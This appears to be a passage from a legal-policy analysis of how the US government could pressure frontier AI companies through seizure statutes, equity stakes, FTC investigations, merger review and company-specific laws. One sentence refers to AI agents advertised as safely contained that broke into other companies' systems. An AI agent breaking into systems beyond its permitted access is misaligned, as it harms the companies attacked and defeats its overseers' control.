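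The company's best answer is that the *Monsanto* rule covers only a taking "duly authorized by law". In *Youngstown*, President Truman's lawyers also argued that the steel companies could claim compensation later. The Supreme Court upheld an injunction anyway, partly because it was doubtful whether owners could recover anything for a seizure that no law permitted. An order for weights without statutory authority would be open to the same challenge, even if the government offered to pay. The gap in the DPA therefore matters more to an AI company than the exact test for a taking.

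The government would reply that a judge must first decide whether the statute authorizes the order, and that the judge may be reluctant to delay the military in the meantime if the company can be compensated. The steel companies got their mills back the day they won, but model weights are much harder to recover.

Section 1500 of the same title also bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim against the government while the company has a suit pending elsewhere over essentially the same facts. A company that first asks a district court to block the order may have to wait until that case ends before it can claim any money.

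## Seizure and government ownership

The government could take over the company itself instead of taking a copy of the weights. In a full seizure, it would keep the company permanently and owe the shareholders the company's value, which for Anthropic was recently $965 billion. In a temporary operation, officials take possession of a plant and run it while the owners keep title and collect rent. The government could also take an equity stake, usually by agreement, and leave the existing managers in charge. American presidents who took over unwilling companies have mostly chosen temporary operation.

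### From the railways to the steel mills

President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917, when war traffic had congested the eastern ports. A 1916 law let him take over transport in wartime, and Congress then guaranteed the owners an income based on their recent earnings. The government returned the railways to their owners 26 months after taking control.

During the Second World War the US government took over dozens of plants, often to settle labour disputes. The best-known target was Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer that refused to follow a government board's order to extend its union contract. In April 1944 soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his Chicago office, and in December the army took over company sites in several cities. The law covered facilities for producing "articles or materials" useful to the war, and in January 1945 a district judge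 ruled that it didn't apply to Montgomery Ward because selling goods was not production. An appeals court disagreed in June, but the government returned the business before the Supreme Court could rule.

The steel seizure of 1952 differed from both because no statute authorized it. During the Korean War, the steelworkers called a national strike for 9 April. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's mills. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Sawyer made the companies' presidents his operating managers. They carried on as before and could still pay dividends.

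The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge issued an injunction on 30 April, 22 days after the seizure order, but an appeals court suspended it the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, heard it on 12 and 13 May and ruled for the companies on 2 June. That was extremely fast for the Supreme Court, but by then the government had held the mills for 55 days without legal authority.

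Six of the nine justices voted against the seizure. Justice Hugo Black, writing for five of them, held that no statute allowed it and that the president's command of the armed forces did not let him take private property to keep production going. Congress had considered seizure as a remedy for strikes in 1947 and rejected it, which put Truman in the weakest category of Jackson's scheme. Black had no doubt that Congress could authorise such a taking.

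In his concurring opinion, Justice Felix Frankfurter declined to say how he would have judged a short seizure that ended automatically unless Congress approved it. After an AI accident, a president might take over a data centre for a week on those terms and cite Frankfurter. But Frankfurter was writing only for himself, and Black's reasoning has no exception for brief seizures.

### The seizure laws that survive

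Justice Frankfurter counted at least 16 laws since 1916 in which Congress had allowed seizures. All of them set limits, and most soon expired. The requisition title of the Defense Production Act lapsed in 1953. Truman's lawyers had already called its seizure procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the steel crisis.

The surviving seizure power most useful to a president in peacetime is section 18 of the 1948 draft law, now 50 U.S.C. § 3816 (*Utilization of industry*). It requires neither a war nor a declared emergency. The president must determine that prompt delivery of an article or material for the armed forces is in the interest of national security, then order it from a company capable of producing it. If the company refuses to fill the order or give it priority, the president may take "immediate possession of any plant, mine, or other facility of such person".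 The government pays rent for the seized facility. Wilfully refusing to give the order priority or fill it on time is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

Congress requires the president to notify the armed services committees of any order worth more than $25 million and wait for 60 days of congressional session, during which either house can disapprove the order. The Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Chadha* probably makes that one-house veto unenforceable, but the company could still argue that the president has to wait. A smaller order could take effect immediately.

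The Pentagon's own statute, 10 U.S.C. § 4882 (*Industrial mobilization*), applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". It doesn't require Congress to have declared the war, so government lawyers could point to any serious fighting abroad. The president may take over a plant that makes arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or could readily be converted to make them, if its owner or operator refuses an order or refuses to sell at a price the department considers reasonable. An older law, *Procurement of Ships and Material During War*, covers factories for ships and naval war material. Wilson's power over transport also survives, but it is no use against an AI company.

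### Is a data centre a plant?

Suppose the Pentagon placed a $20 million order under section 3816 for a version of Claude without usage restrictions, and Anthropic refused. To seize anything, the government would first have to show that it had ordered an article or material. Access over a network probably doesn't qualify. A copy of the weights delivered on a drive looks more like an article, though the company would say it was being forced to sell a trade secret rather than a product.

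A data centre fits the words "other facility" quite well, but the words "of such person" are harder to satisfy. If Anthropic rents its computers from Amazon, the building belongs to Amazon, which has not refused an order. The government might argue that a lease is enough to make the rented space Anthropic's facility, or it might send the order to Amazon and seize the building if Amazon refused. Amazon would probably comply as far as it could, and then the government would have no ground for taking the building.

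Section 4882 avoids the ownership problem because it covers whoever operates the plant. But the plant must be one for "manufacturing", and software on rented machines is very different from an arms factory. The government's best precedent is the appeals court ruling on Montgomery Ward, which read a law about production broadly enough to cover a retailer during World War II. A court today would probably read the words more strictly, at least for an order to supply a service, though an order for a copy of the weights would be a closer case.

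The model itself is neither a plant nor a facility, but officials who lawfully took over a data centre could argue that the files on its machines came with it, as furnaces come with a steel mill. Even if that argument succeeded, they might be unable to use encrypted files without the keys.

Both laws let the government operate a facility to produce what it ordered, so they are a poor basis for halting a model. Officials who took over a data centre could in practice decide which programs ran there. But if they placed an order they didn't need, just to provoke a refusal and stop the company's training run, a judge would probably recognise the pretext.

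### Keeping a seized company running

Truman could run the steel industry with a few pages of instructions because the workers had agreed to stay on the job and the managers obeyed. The government would be in a much weaker position at an AI company whose employees opposed the takeover. It can't lawfully force them to stay, and rivals would quickly offer them jobs. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

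Resignations matter less if the government only wants to keep an existing model in service. A cloud company's engineers could probably run it for months, and a few willing employees could help fix faults. Retraining the model or building the next one would require many of the research staff. If they resigned, a seizure might give the government a model that became steadily less useful.

Officials could leave the managers in place, as Sawyer did. That works when the managers, like the steel executives, object to the seizure but not to the work. It would work badly when the dispute is about what the product may do. If the company rents its computers, the government would also need the host's cooperation or a second seizure. These practical limits give officials a strong reason to prefer a deal.

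### Intel gives up a tenth of itself

In August 2025 President Trump demanded the resignation of Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, over his past investments in China. When Tan went to the White House on 11 August, Trump told him that the United States should be given 10 per cent of the company, and they reached a deal eleven days later.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) sets out the terms. The government agreed to pay $8.9 billion, most of it in subsidies already awarded under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to encourage chip production in America. In return Intel issued up to 433 million new shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, at a discount to the market price. The government also got warrants to buy about 240 million more shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent. The Commerce Department released Intel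 from most of its obligations under the original grant.

The government's shares in Intel give it very little formal control. Intel described them as a passive holding with no board seat and no special access to information. The Commerce Department must vote as the board recommends, except on a few matters such as proposals that would damage Intel's relationship with the government. The warrants have more effect because they make it expensive for Intel to sell its factories.

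The legal basis for taking shares in companies that receive CHIPS Act funding is weak but arguable. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains that the Act neither authorises nor forbids taking shares, and that the Commerce Department may make contracts "on such terms as it may determine appropriate". In 2022 the Senate considered but never adopted an amendment that would have required recipients to give the government equity or warrants. This gives critics of such stakes a little support, but the Senate only declined to require them and did not forbid them.

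The Pentagon took a stake in the mining company MP Materials, apparently under Title III of the DPA. Title III lets it make purchases and investments "without regard to the limitations of existing law" as long as Congress has appropriated the money. The Pentagon could try the same with a willing AI company. A controlling stake would be harder to justify, because a 1945 law bars agencies from acquiring a corporation to act as an agency unless Congress has specifically authorised it.

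A company that has signed such a deal is unlikely to sue, so the challenge to the Intel stake came from a shareholder, Richard Paisner, who sued Intel's directors and Lutnick on 5 March 2026. The D&O Diary's *Intel derivative suit tests governance implications of government equity stakes* (2026) reports his claim that the board approved an unlawful contract under extortionate threats and got nothing meaningful in return. In April the government moved the case from Delaware's business court to a federal one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026).

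Documents that became public in November support part of his account. Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel* describes internal notes in which a Commerce lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said that the board could refuse, but that he couldn't predict the consequences. Intel's lawyers respond that the two sides did negotiate and that the deal made the money available at once, according to UA.News' *Lawsuit alleges Trump administration pressured Intel over 10% stake*. Intel's share price had also roughly quintupled by June 2026, which makes damages harder to claim but doesn't show that the deal was lawful.

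The court had apparently not ruled on the legality of the stake by early December. In the Financial Times' *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, a former assistant defence secretary welcomed the suit because Congress seemed unable to challenge the administration's reading of the law. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration might find the transactions "unauthorized, void or voidable".

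Intel was short of cash and waiting for government money, whereas Anthropic has plenty of cash and no comparable grant to lose. Officials would therefore need a different threat, such as an export control. Lawfare expects that someone will eventually sue if the government regularly demands shares in return for contracts or licences.

### One share in U.S. Steel

The U.S. government's special share in U.S. Steel gives it more power than its 433 million shares in Intel. The special share lets the government veto certain decisions, including moving the company's headquarters abroad, cutting promised investments and relocating jobs, and the veto has no expiry date. In September 2025 the administration reportedly invoked the veto to stop U.S. Steel from halting work at a plant in Illinois, and the company changed its plans.

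The share came out of the CFIUS review of Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. Under the statute, the committee may "negotiate, enter into or impose" conditions that reduce the security risk from a foreign deal. According to Lawfare, this doesn't rule out a special share, though the parties can always abandon the deal instead of accepting one. Neither company had reason to challenge the share in court, since both wanted the purchase to go ahead.

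A similar share in an AI company could let the government veto a model's release or its withdrawal from military use. But CFIUS could ask for one only to address the risks of a particular foreign investment. A company funded by Americans could grant one voluntarily, or Congress could require it to.

### Proposals for the frontier companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would require the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, to transfer a 50% stake to a national fund, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. The fund would hold voting shares and half the board seats. Sanders wants workers to share the profits and the public to have a say in how the technology develops. With half the board, the government could block a release but would need at least one other director's vote to order one.

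The companies would call the transfer a taking, which requires compensation, and half of Anthropic alone would cost more than $480 billion at its recent valuation. Sanders might present it as a tax paid in shares, since the government doesn't compensate people for taxes. No court has ruled on a tax quite like that.

Senior officials had meanwhile held early talks with AI companies about giving up shares voluntarily, according to a report relayed by Dolan in *Automatic for the people?*. Trump said the idea "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". In July, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Altman was suggesting that each leading company give the government a 5 per cent stake. That plan would need congressional action, and a stake of that size would do almost nothing to secure any of the four demands.

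Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, defends small, non-voting government stakes, at least in companies that benefit from public computing power, contracts or energy. The public would share in the gains, and the companies might win back some trust. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants full public ownership because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that rich men shouldn't control. His argument is strongest if one accepts that comparison, since nobody would let a private company decide how to use nuclear weapons, but it is weaker when applied to a product that millions of people use for everyday tasks such as writing emails.

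Republicans and some Democrats dislike the whole approach. Democratic Senator John Fetterman said Sanders's plan sounded "communist", according to Chalfant's *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms* (2026). Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution prompts calls for central control. The Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) warns that a government with shares in one company puts that company's competitors at a disadvantage and has endless opportunities for corruption.

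Ownership also gives the government a conflict of interest. If it had owned half of Anthropic in June, it would have lost money by suspending Fable 5 and might have waited longer. If it had instead owned half of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it might have acted sooner. Supporters can answer that a public owner would learn about a flaw earlier and could have it fixed without an order, but this is true only if its directors understand the technology and the staff tell them the truth.

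On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its other leaders include Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon against Anthropic. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Clayton opposes a pause and thinks existing laws can deal with harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The announcement did not mention seizing companies or buying shares in them, and the force's charter calls for better responses to AI incidents under existing authorities. Those authorities might allow the government to take another minority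 stake by agreement, but they would hardly allow a takeover.

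## Antitrust, merger review and investigations as pressure

Andrew Ferguson, who sits on the White House's new AI task force, can coerce a company without taking anything from it. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law and, along with the Justice Department, antitrust law, the law against monopolies and collusion. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC also plans to question the top executives of both companies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

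Officials need far less evidence to open an inquiry than to win a case, and the company starts paying for the inquiry at once.

### Demands for information

A civil investigative demand can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. The company may ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw it. If the FTC refuses and the company still doesn't comply, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to enforce the demand, and the company faces no penalty unless it disobeys the court's order. But judges nearly always side with the FTC. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the FTC may investigate a company "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The demand need only be reasonably specific and relevant to something the FTC may investigate.

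Most companies therefore negotiate over the scope and then comply. Lawyers may spend months searching engineers' messages, and executives have to prepare for questioning. The FTC must keep most of what it collects confidential, though it can share material with other law-enforcement agencies and with Congress. A company going public must also tell investors about any important investigation. Anthropic had been preparing to list its shares since June, so even an inquiry that found nothing could lower its share price or delay the offering.

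Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order companies to report on their business even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. Unlike Commerce's surveys under the DPA, these studies need no connection with defence. The commission usually sends the orders to fewer than ten companies, because federal paperwork rules require White House approval for ten or more. In September 2025, for example, it questioned seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions to children. A 6(b) study often takes a year or more and ends in a report rather than a penalty, but officials can use what they learn to decide whom to investigate next.

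### The inquiry of 2026

A senior FTC official told Reuters on 30 September that the commission was examining the whole industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The announcement came a day after the companies signed the White House accord (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The FTC had opened the inquiry in the summer, so it was not a response to the accord.

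*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the probe concerns risks to consumers, not competition, and that the FTC has not said whether it has found any violation. The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. It might be deceptive for a company to advertise its agents as safely contained if they then broke into other companies' systems, or to sign the accord and ignore it.

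The FTC's inquiry looks like ordinary enforcement so far. The companies themselves disclosed the incidents it covers, and the FTC sent demands to OpenAI as well as Anthropic, although OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon. The inquiry would look more like pressure if officials offered to drop Anthropic from it in return for Anthropic signing a new Pentagon contract. One useful test is whether what officials want would fix the harm they allege.

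If the FTC finds a violation, it will probably seek a consent order, a settlement that typically lasts twenty years and carries penalties of more than $50,000 for each breach. An order can also require a company to delete a model. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition algorithms it had built from users' photographs without proper consent. An order like that would come close to the demand to halt a model, but the FTC would need the company's agreement or a favourable judgment, and either would take months at least.

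### Permission to merge

A merger gives officials more leverage, because the companies can't complete it until a waiting period ends. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the parties to a large deal must notify both the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait 30 days. One of the two agencies takes the case. If it issues a "second request" for more information, the parties must wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied, according to the FTC. The agency has to ask a court to block the merger, but parties sometimes abandon a deal once they learn that a challenge is likely.

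Complying with a second request takes roughly 8 to 38 weeks, and the whole process takes between 5 and 13.5 months, according to Collins (2026, *Unit 2. The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process*). The average serious investigation lasted 9.9 months in the first half of 2026, down from 12.3 in 2025, according to figures Collins cites from the law firm Dechert. During that time, the target's employees may leave and its customers may delay signing contracts. The risk continues after clearance, because the antitrust agencies have more freedom than CFIUS to challenge a merger they have already let through.

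The initial filing is fairly light. The FTC introduced a much more demanding form in February 2025, but a Texas judge struck it down a year later because the commission had not shown that the form's benefits outweighed its costs.

A frontier company's exposure to merger review depends mainly on whether its deals require notification. They generally do if the buyer will hold more than $133.9 million in voting shares or assets, though deals of up to $535.5 million require it only if the parties are also large enough. Non-voting shares are exempt, and Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold shares of this kind. A stock market listing doesn't require a merger filing either. Merger review is therefore a much greater threat to a company that wants to buy a competitor or be bought by one than to a company that only wants to raise money.

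### Conditions unrelated to competition

The Trump administration has repeatedly obtained political concessions from companies that needed a merger approved. In May 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved Verizon's $20 billion purchase of Frontier, another telecommunications company, a day after Verizon promised to end its diversity programmes. In July the FCC approved Skydance's takeover of Paramount, the owner of the CBS television network, after Skydance promised to have no diversity programmes and to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS. Three weeks before the approval, Paramount had paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit that President Trump had brought over a CBS interview.

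The FCC, which gave those two approvals, has an unusually broad mandate because it decides whether a transfer of licences serves the "public interest". Its chairman regarded diversity programmes as unlawful discrimination. To block a merger, the antitrust agencies have to show a court that it may substantially reduce competition. But the FTC obtained a similar concession in June 2025, when it let the advertising group Omnicom buy its competitor Interpublic for about $13.5 billion. Omnicom agreed not to join other companies in withholding advertising from publishers because of their politics, although it could still follow an individual client's instructions.

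The FTC had a competition argument for that condition. Competitors that agree to boycott someone may be breaking antitrust law, and a merger that leaves fewer large agencies makes such an agreement easier. But Ferguson had also made advertiser boycotts a political cause, and conservative publishers had the most to gain from the condition. Most settlements in those months were far less controversial. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2025) describes four that only required companies to sell overlapping businesses. For example, Synopsys and Ansys, which make design software for engineers, had to sell three products to complete a $35 billion merger.

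An AI company that wanted a merger approved could offer a similar concession, such as accepting the "any lawful use" clause. A judge has to approve the Justice Department's antitrust settlements after a period for public comment, and might question an unrelated promise in one. The FTC's consent orders don't need a judge's approval. Officials at either agency could also leave the promise out of the settlement and accept it in a separate letter, which might escape review altogether.

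### Real competition questions

AI companies raise serious antitrust questions, even when an investigation is suspected of having political motives. In January 2024 the FTC used section 6(b) to order Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to explain their partnerships. A year later, commissioners of both parties voted to publish the staff's report. The staff found that the cloud companies had gained rights to consult on or control some of the developers' decisions and to receive a share of their revenue. The developers had also committed to spend much of the money invested in them on the investor's own cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for a developer to change cloud providers, limit other companies' access to chips and engineers, and give the investor sensitive information about a competitor.

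The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but officials who open a case against one of these partnerships could cite the concerns in it, which the FTC developed under President Biden, before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

In June 2026, SpaceX, which owns xAI, announced that it would buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to Verdict, so the agency involved probably made no second request or dropped it quickly. The agency had a plausible reason for concern, because Cursor relied heavily on models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with their coding tools, as WTOP News' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) explains.

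Nvidia expects to complete its $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia control an important channel for distributing AI and use it against competitors, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. The department is also looking into whether Nvidia offered customers more AI chips if they bought its other products. This matters to frontier developers because they compete for those chips.

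Nvidia dominates its market and xAI doesn't, which is a good enough reason to examine Nvidia's deal more closely. A critic might still see favouritism in the quick approval for Elon Musk, a major donor to Trump, but Nvidia's chief executive is also close to Trump, who has disclosed owning Nvidia shares. NDTV found no sign that Trump was involved in the investigation.

### Suits that take years

If a company refuses to settle a monopoly case, the government may need five years to win it. The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020. A judge found an illegal monopoly in August 2024 and ordered remedies in September 2025, including sharing some search data with competitors. The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and lost in November 2025.

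The Google case shows that an antitrust judgment can make a company hand over valuable information. But a judge orders this to restore competition, so the information goes to competitors, not the Pentagon. An antitrust judgment is also unlikely to make a company remove its usage restrictions for the military, and the models at issue would be long obsolete by the time the case ended. A full suit is therefore a poor way to enforce any of the four demands, although the prospect of five years of litigation may persuade a company to concede something early.

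### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Until recently, an FTC commissioner could have refused a president who wanted an investigation of a company he disliked, because the statute let presidents dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, President Trump nevertheless fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, writing that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", as quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts.

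On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss at will those who exercise it for him. The FTC exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had upheld for-cause removal protection for FTC commissioners. Justice Sotomayor, joined in dissent by Kagan and Jackson, objected that the decision upset more than a century of law and practice.

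The president has always controlled the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers, so *Slaughter* mainly removes a difference between the department and the FTC. The ruling makes a threat from the White House more credible, because an FTC chairman who ignored it could lose his job that day. It doesn't give the FTC new powers over companies, and the commission still has to go to court to enforce its demands. Congress could require votes from both parties before the FTC acts, but Justice Gorsuch expects presidents to veto any bill that reduces their control.

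The decision might even help a company that claims retaliation. Government lawyers could once have dismissed a president's angry posts as the opinions of someone who did not run the FTC. That argument is harder to make now, though the company would still have to show that the posts were connected to the investigation.

### *Media Matters v. FTC*

Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the press, mounted the most successful recent defence against an FTC demand. It had reported that advertisements on Musk's social network X appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. In May 2025 the FTC demanded the group's communications about labelling content as hate speech or misinformation, all its studies of social-media advertising with the underlying data and code, and its regular financial statements and budgets (D.C. Circuit, 2025).

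Media Matters sued in June, and in August Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand because it was probably retaliation for protected speech. The FTC had argued that she couldn't hear the case until the agency asked a court to enforce the demand. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, called it "almost unheard of" for a judge to stop an agency at that stage.

The evidence of motive was unusually good. Reason (2026) recounts that Ferguson, while seeking the chairmanship, promoted his record of standing up to "the radical left" and promised to investigate advertiser boycotts. He then hired several vocal critics of Media Matters. Even so, the D.C. Circuit split two to one in October when it refused to suspend the injunction. In dissent, Judge Justin Walker called the evidence of retaliation "sparse" (Today's General Counsel, *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in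 FTC Subpoena Fight*).

The court heard the appeal on 13 April 2026. A week later the FTC told the court that it had withdrawn the demand, and the court dismissed the appeal on 4 May, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Media Matters (2026) says the FTC also promised in a binding settlement never to send it a similar demand. By withdrawing the demand, the FTC avoided a full appellate ruling that other targets could have cited. The Cato Institute (2026), which supported Media Matters in court, says the group had meanwhile cut back its reporting and other organisations had avoided working with it.

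Five days before that dismissal, the Supreme Court made early challenges somewhat easier. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, it held unanimously that a state's subpoena for sensitive information about donors had already injured the recipient, even though no court had enforced it. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) argues that the ruling could also help companies that receive civil investigative demands. But the ruling only lets recipients bring a challenge. Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* notes that the justices did not decide whether the subpoena was valid, so recipients still have to show concrete harm or an excessive demand.

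Anthropic would find it harder to challenge the FTC's October demand than Media Matters did to challenge its own. The FTC is asking Anthropic about break-ins and safeguards, which are plainly within its authority, and it sent a demand to OpenAI as well. If the FTC asked for Anthropic's correspondence with critics of the administration, or for records of the company's lobbying on AI policy, Anthropic's case would be much closer to that of Media Matters. The court would then apply the retaliation test that Judge Lin used against the Pentagon.

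### Why claims of selective enforcement fail

A company might also complain that officials pursued it while ignoring competitors that did the same thing. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), a maker of car parts asked the courts to postpone an FTC order until its competitors faced similar ones. The Supreme Court refused. It held that because the FTC has limited resources, it may decide whom to pursue first unless it plainly abuses that discretion.

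The company also has trouble getting the evidence it needs. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a criminal case about racial bias, the Court held that defendants can't search the government's files for proof of discrimination until they produce some evidence that prosecutors spared similar people. Courts presume that officials act properly. An AI company would have to find a competitor that officials had spared despite nearly the same model, safeguards and incidents, and officials could almost always point to a difference. The rule is defensible because without it every defendant could delay a sound case by demanding to search the government's files.

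AT&T met this obstacle when it tried to buy Time Warner, the owner of CNN, for $85 billion. Trump had promised during his 2016 campaign to block the deal and often attacked CNN. After his Justice Department sued in November 2017, AT&T asked for records of the department's contacts with the White House. The judge refused because AT&T had not shown that the department had singled it out. Four months later he ruled that the department had failed to prove any harm to competition, and AT&T completed the purchase almost twenty months after announcing it.

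## Statutes aimed at one company

When Congress names a company in a law, the company doesn't have to prove that it was singled out, which AT&T failed to do. It can go straight to arguing that Congress had no right to single it out. In 2024 Congress named TikTok and its Chinese parent ByteDance in the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The law survived every challenge that TikTok brought, but for a year afterward the government declined to enforce it.

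### The TikTok law

The Act puts pressure on TikTok through other companies. It forbids app stores and hosting companies to "distribute, maintain, or update" an app that a foreign adversary controls, with penalties that can reach $5,000 per user. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a law that bars Amazon or Google from hosting its models.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), Congress named ByteDance and TikTok in the statute and let the president add other apps with more than a million monthly users if a foreign adversary controls them and they threaten national security. The ban starts 270 days after an app is covered. It ends if the president determines that a sale of the app removes the adversary's control and any "operational relationship" with the former owner, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm.

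Mike Gallagher, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 5 March 2024. It originally gave ByteDance about six months to sell TikTok, according to Tech Policy Press' *Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*. The House passed it eight days later, 352 to 65. The Senate sent that bill to a committee, so in April the House put a version with a longer deadline into a foreign aid package. The Senate passed the package 79 to 18 on 23 April, and President Biden signed it the next day.

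| Stage | End date | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to signature | 24 April 2024 | 50 |
| Signature to the D.C. Circuit's ruling | 6 December 2024 | 226 |
| D.C. Circuit to the Supreme Court's ruling | 17 January 2025 | 42 |
| Supreme Court to the deadline for a sale | 19 January 2025 | 2 |
| Deadline to the closing of the deal | 22 January 2026 | 368 |
| Whole process | | 688 |

### A year without enforcement

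The deadline arrived with one day left in President Biden's term, and he had already said he wouldn't enforce it (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). TikTok shut down briefly and then resumed service. On 20 January President Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he repeatedly extended that period. Tokmakov (2026), in *TikTok Deal Finalized 2026*, counts five executive orders in all.

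The Act allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, until 19 April 2025 at the latest. According to the law firm Pillsbury, to grant it the president had to certify to Congress that there was a path to a sale, significant progress towards it and binding agreements to carry it out. Fortune (2025) reported that ByteDance and the buyers signed binding agreements only in December 2025, so Trump could not truthfully have certified this in January or April. The deal closed 278 days after the last date the Act allowed.

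Throughout that year, the app stores and hosts relied on a promise not to prosecute them. Their theoretical liability was $850 billion, or $5,000 for each of TikTok's 170 million American users. Congress can therefore pass a law against a company but can't make the president enforce it. A president who decides every few months whether to enforce such a law has a great deal of bargaining power over the company.

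Under the final terms, Oracle, the private-equity firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX together own 45 per cent of a new American company, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026), just below the 20 per cent at which the Act would treat the company as under foreign control. Most of the rest belongs to affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors. Oracle's American cloud hosts the recommendation algorithm for American users, according to Caixin Global (2026). ByteDance developed that algorithm, so the deal may not have ended all cooperation on it, but Congress left that judgment to the president.

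### Bills of attainder

The Constitution forbids Congress from passing a "bill of attainder", a law that punishes particular people without a trial. The English Parliament used such bills to sentence its enemies to death. American courts have extended the ban to milder punishments. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped the pay of three federal employees whom Congress suspected of subversion. The D.C. Circuit has so far assumed, without deciding, that the ban protects companies too.

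A law is a bill of attainder if it singles out a target and punishes it. Judges use three tests to tell a punishment from an ordinary burden. Under the historical test, they compare the burden with traditional punishments such as imprisonment, confiscation and exclusion from a profession. Under the functional test, usually the most important, they ask whether the burden reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment. Under the motivational test, they search the legislative record for evidence of an intent to punish.

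Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus maker that the Commerce Department later banned from the whole American market, lost an attainder case in 2018. The annual defence bill signed in December 2017 had barred federal agencies from using its products, about four and a half months after a senator proposed the government-wide ban. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Judge David Tatel (2018) explained that a law fails the functional test only if its burden is so disproportionate that its stated purpose is not believable. Judges look at whether Congress could have used a milder measure, whether the target can free itself by changing its conduct, and whether Congress spared others who posed the same risk.

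Russian law lets the intelligence services demand a company's help, so removing Kaspersky's software from federal computers had an obvious security purpose. Kaspersky could still sell to everyone else. Courthouse News quotes Tatel as calling the ban "no more than a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". He left open the possibility that a law branding a company disloyal could amount to punishment.

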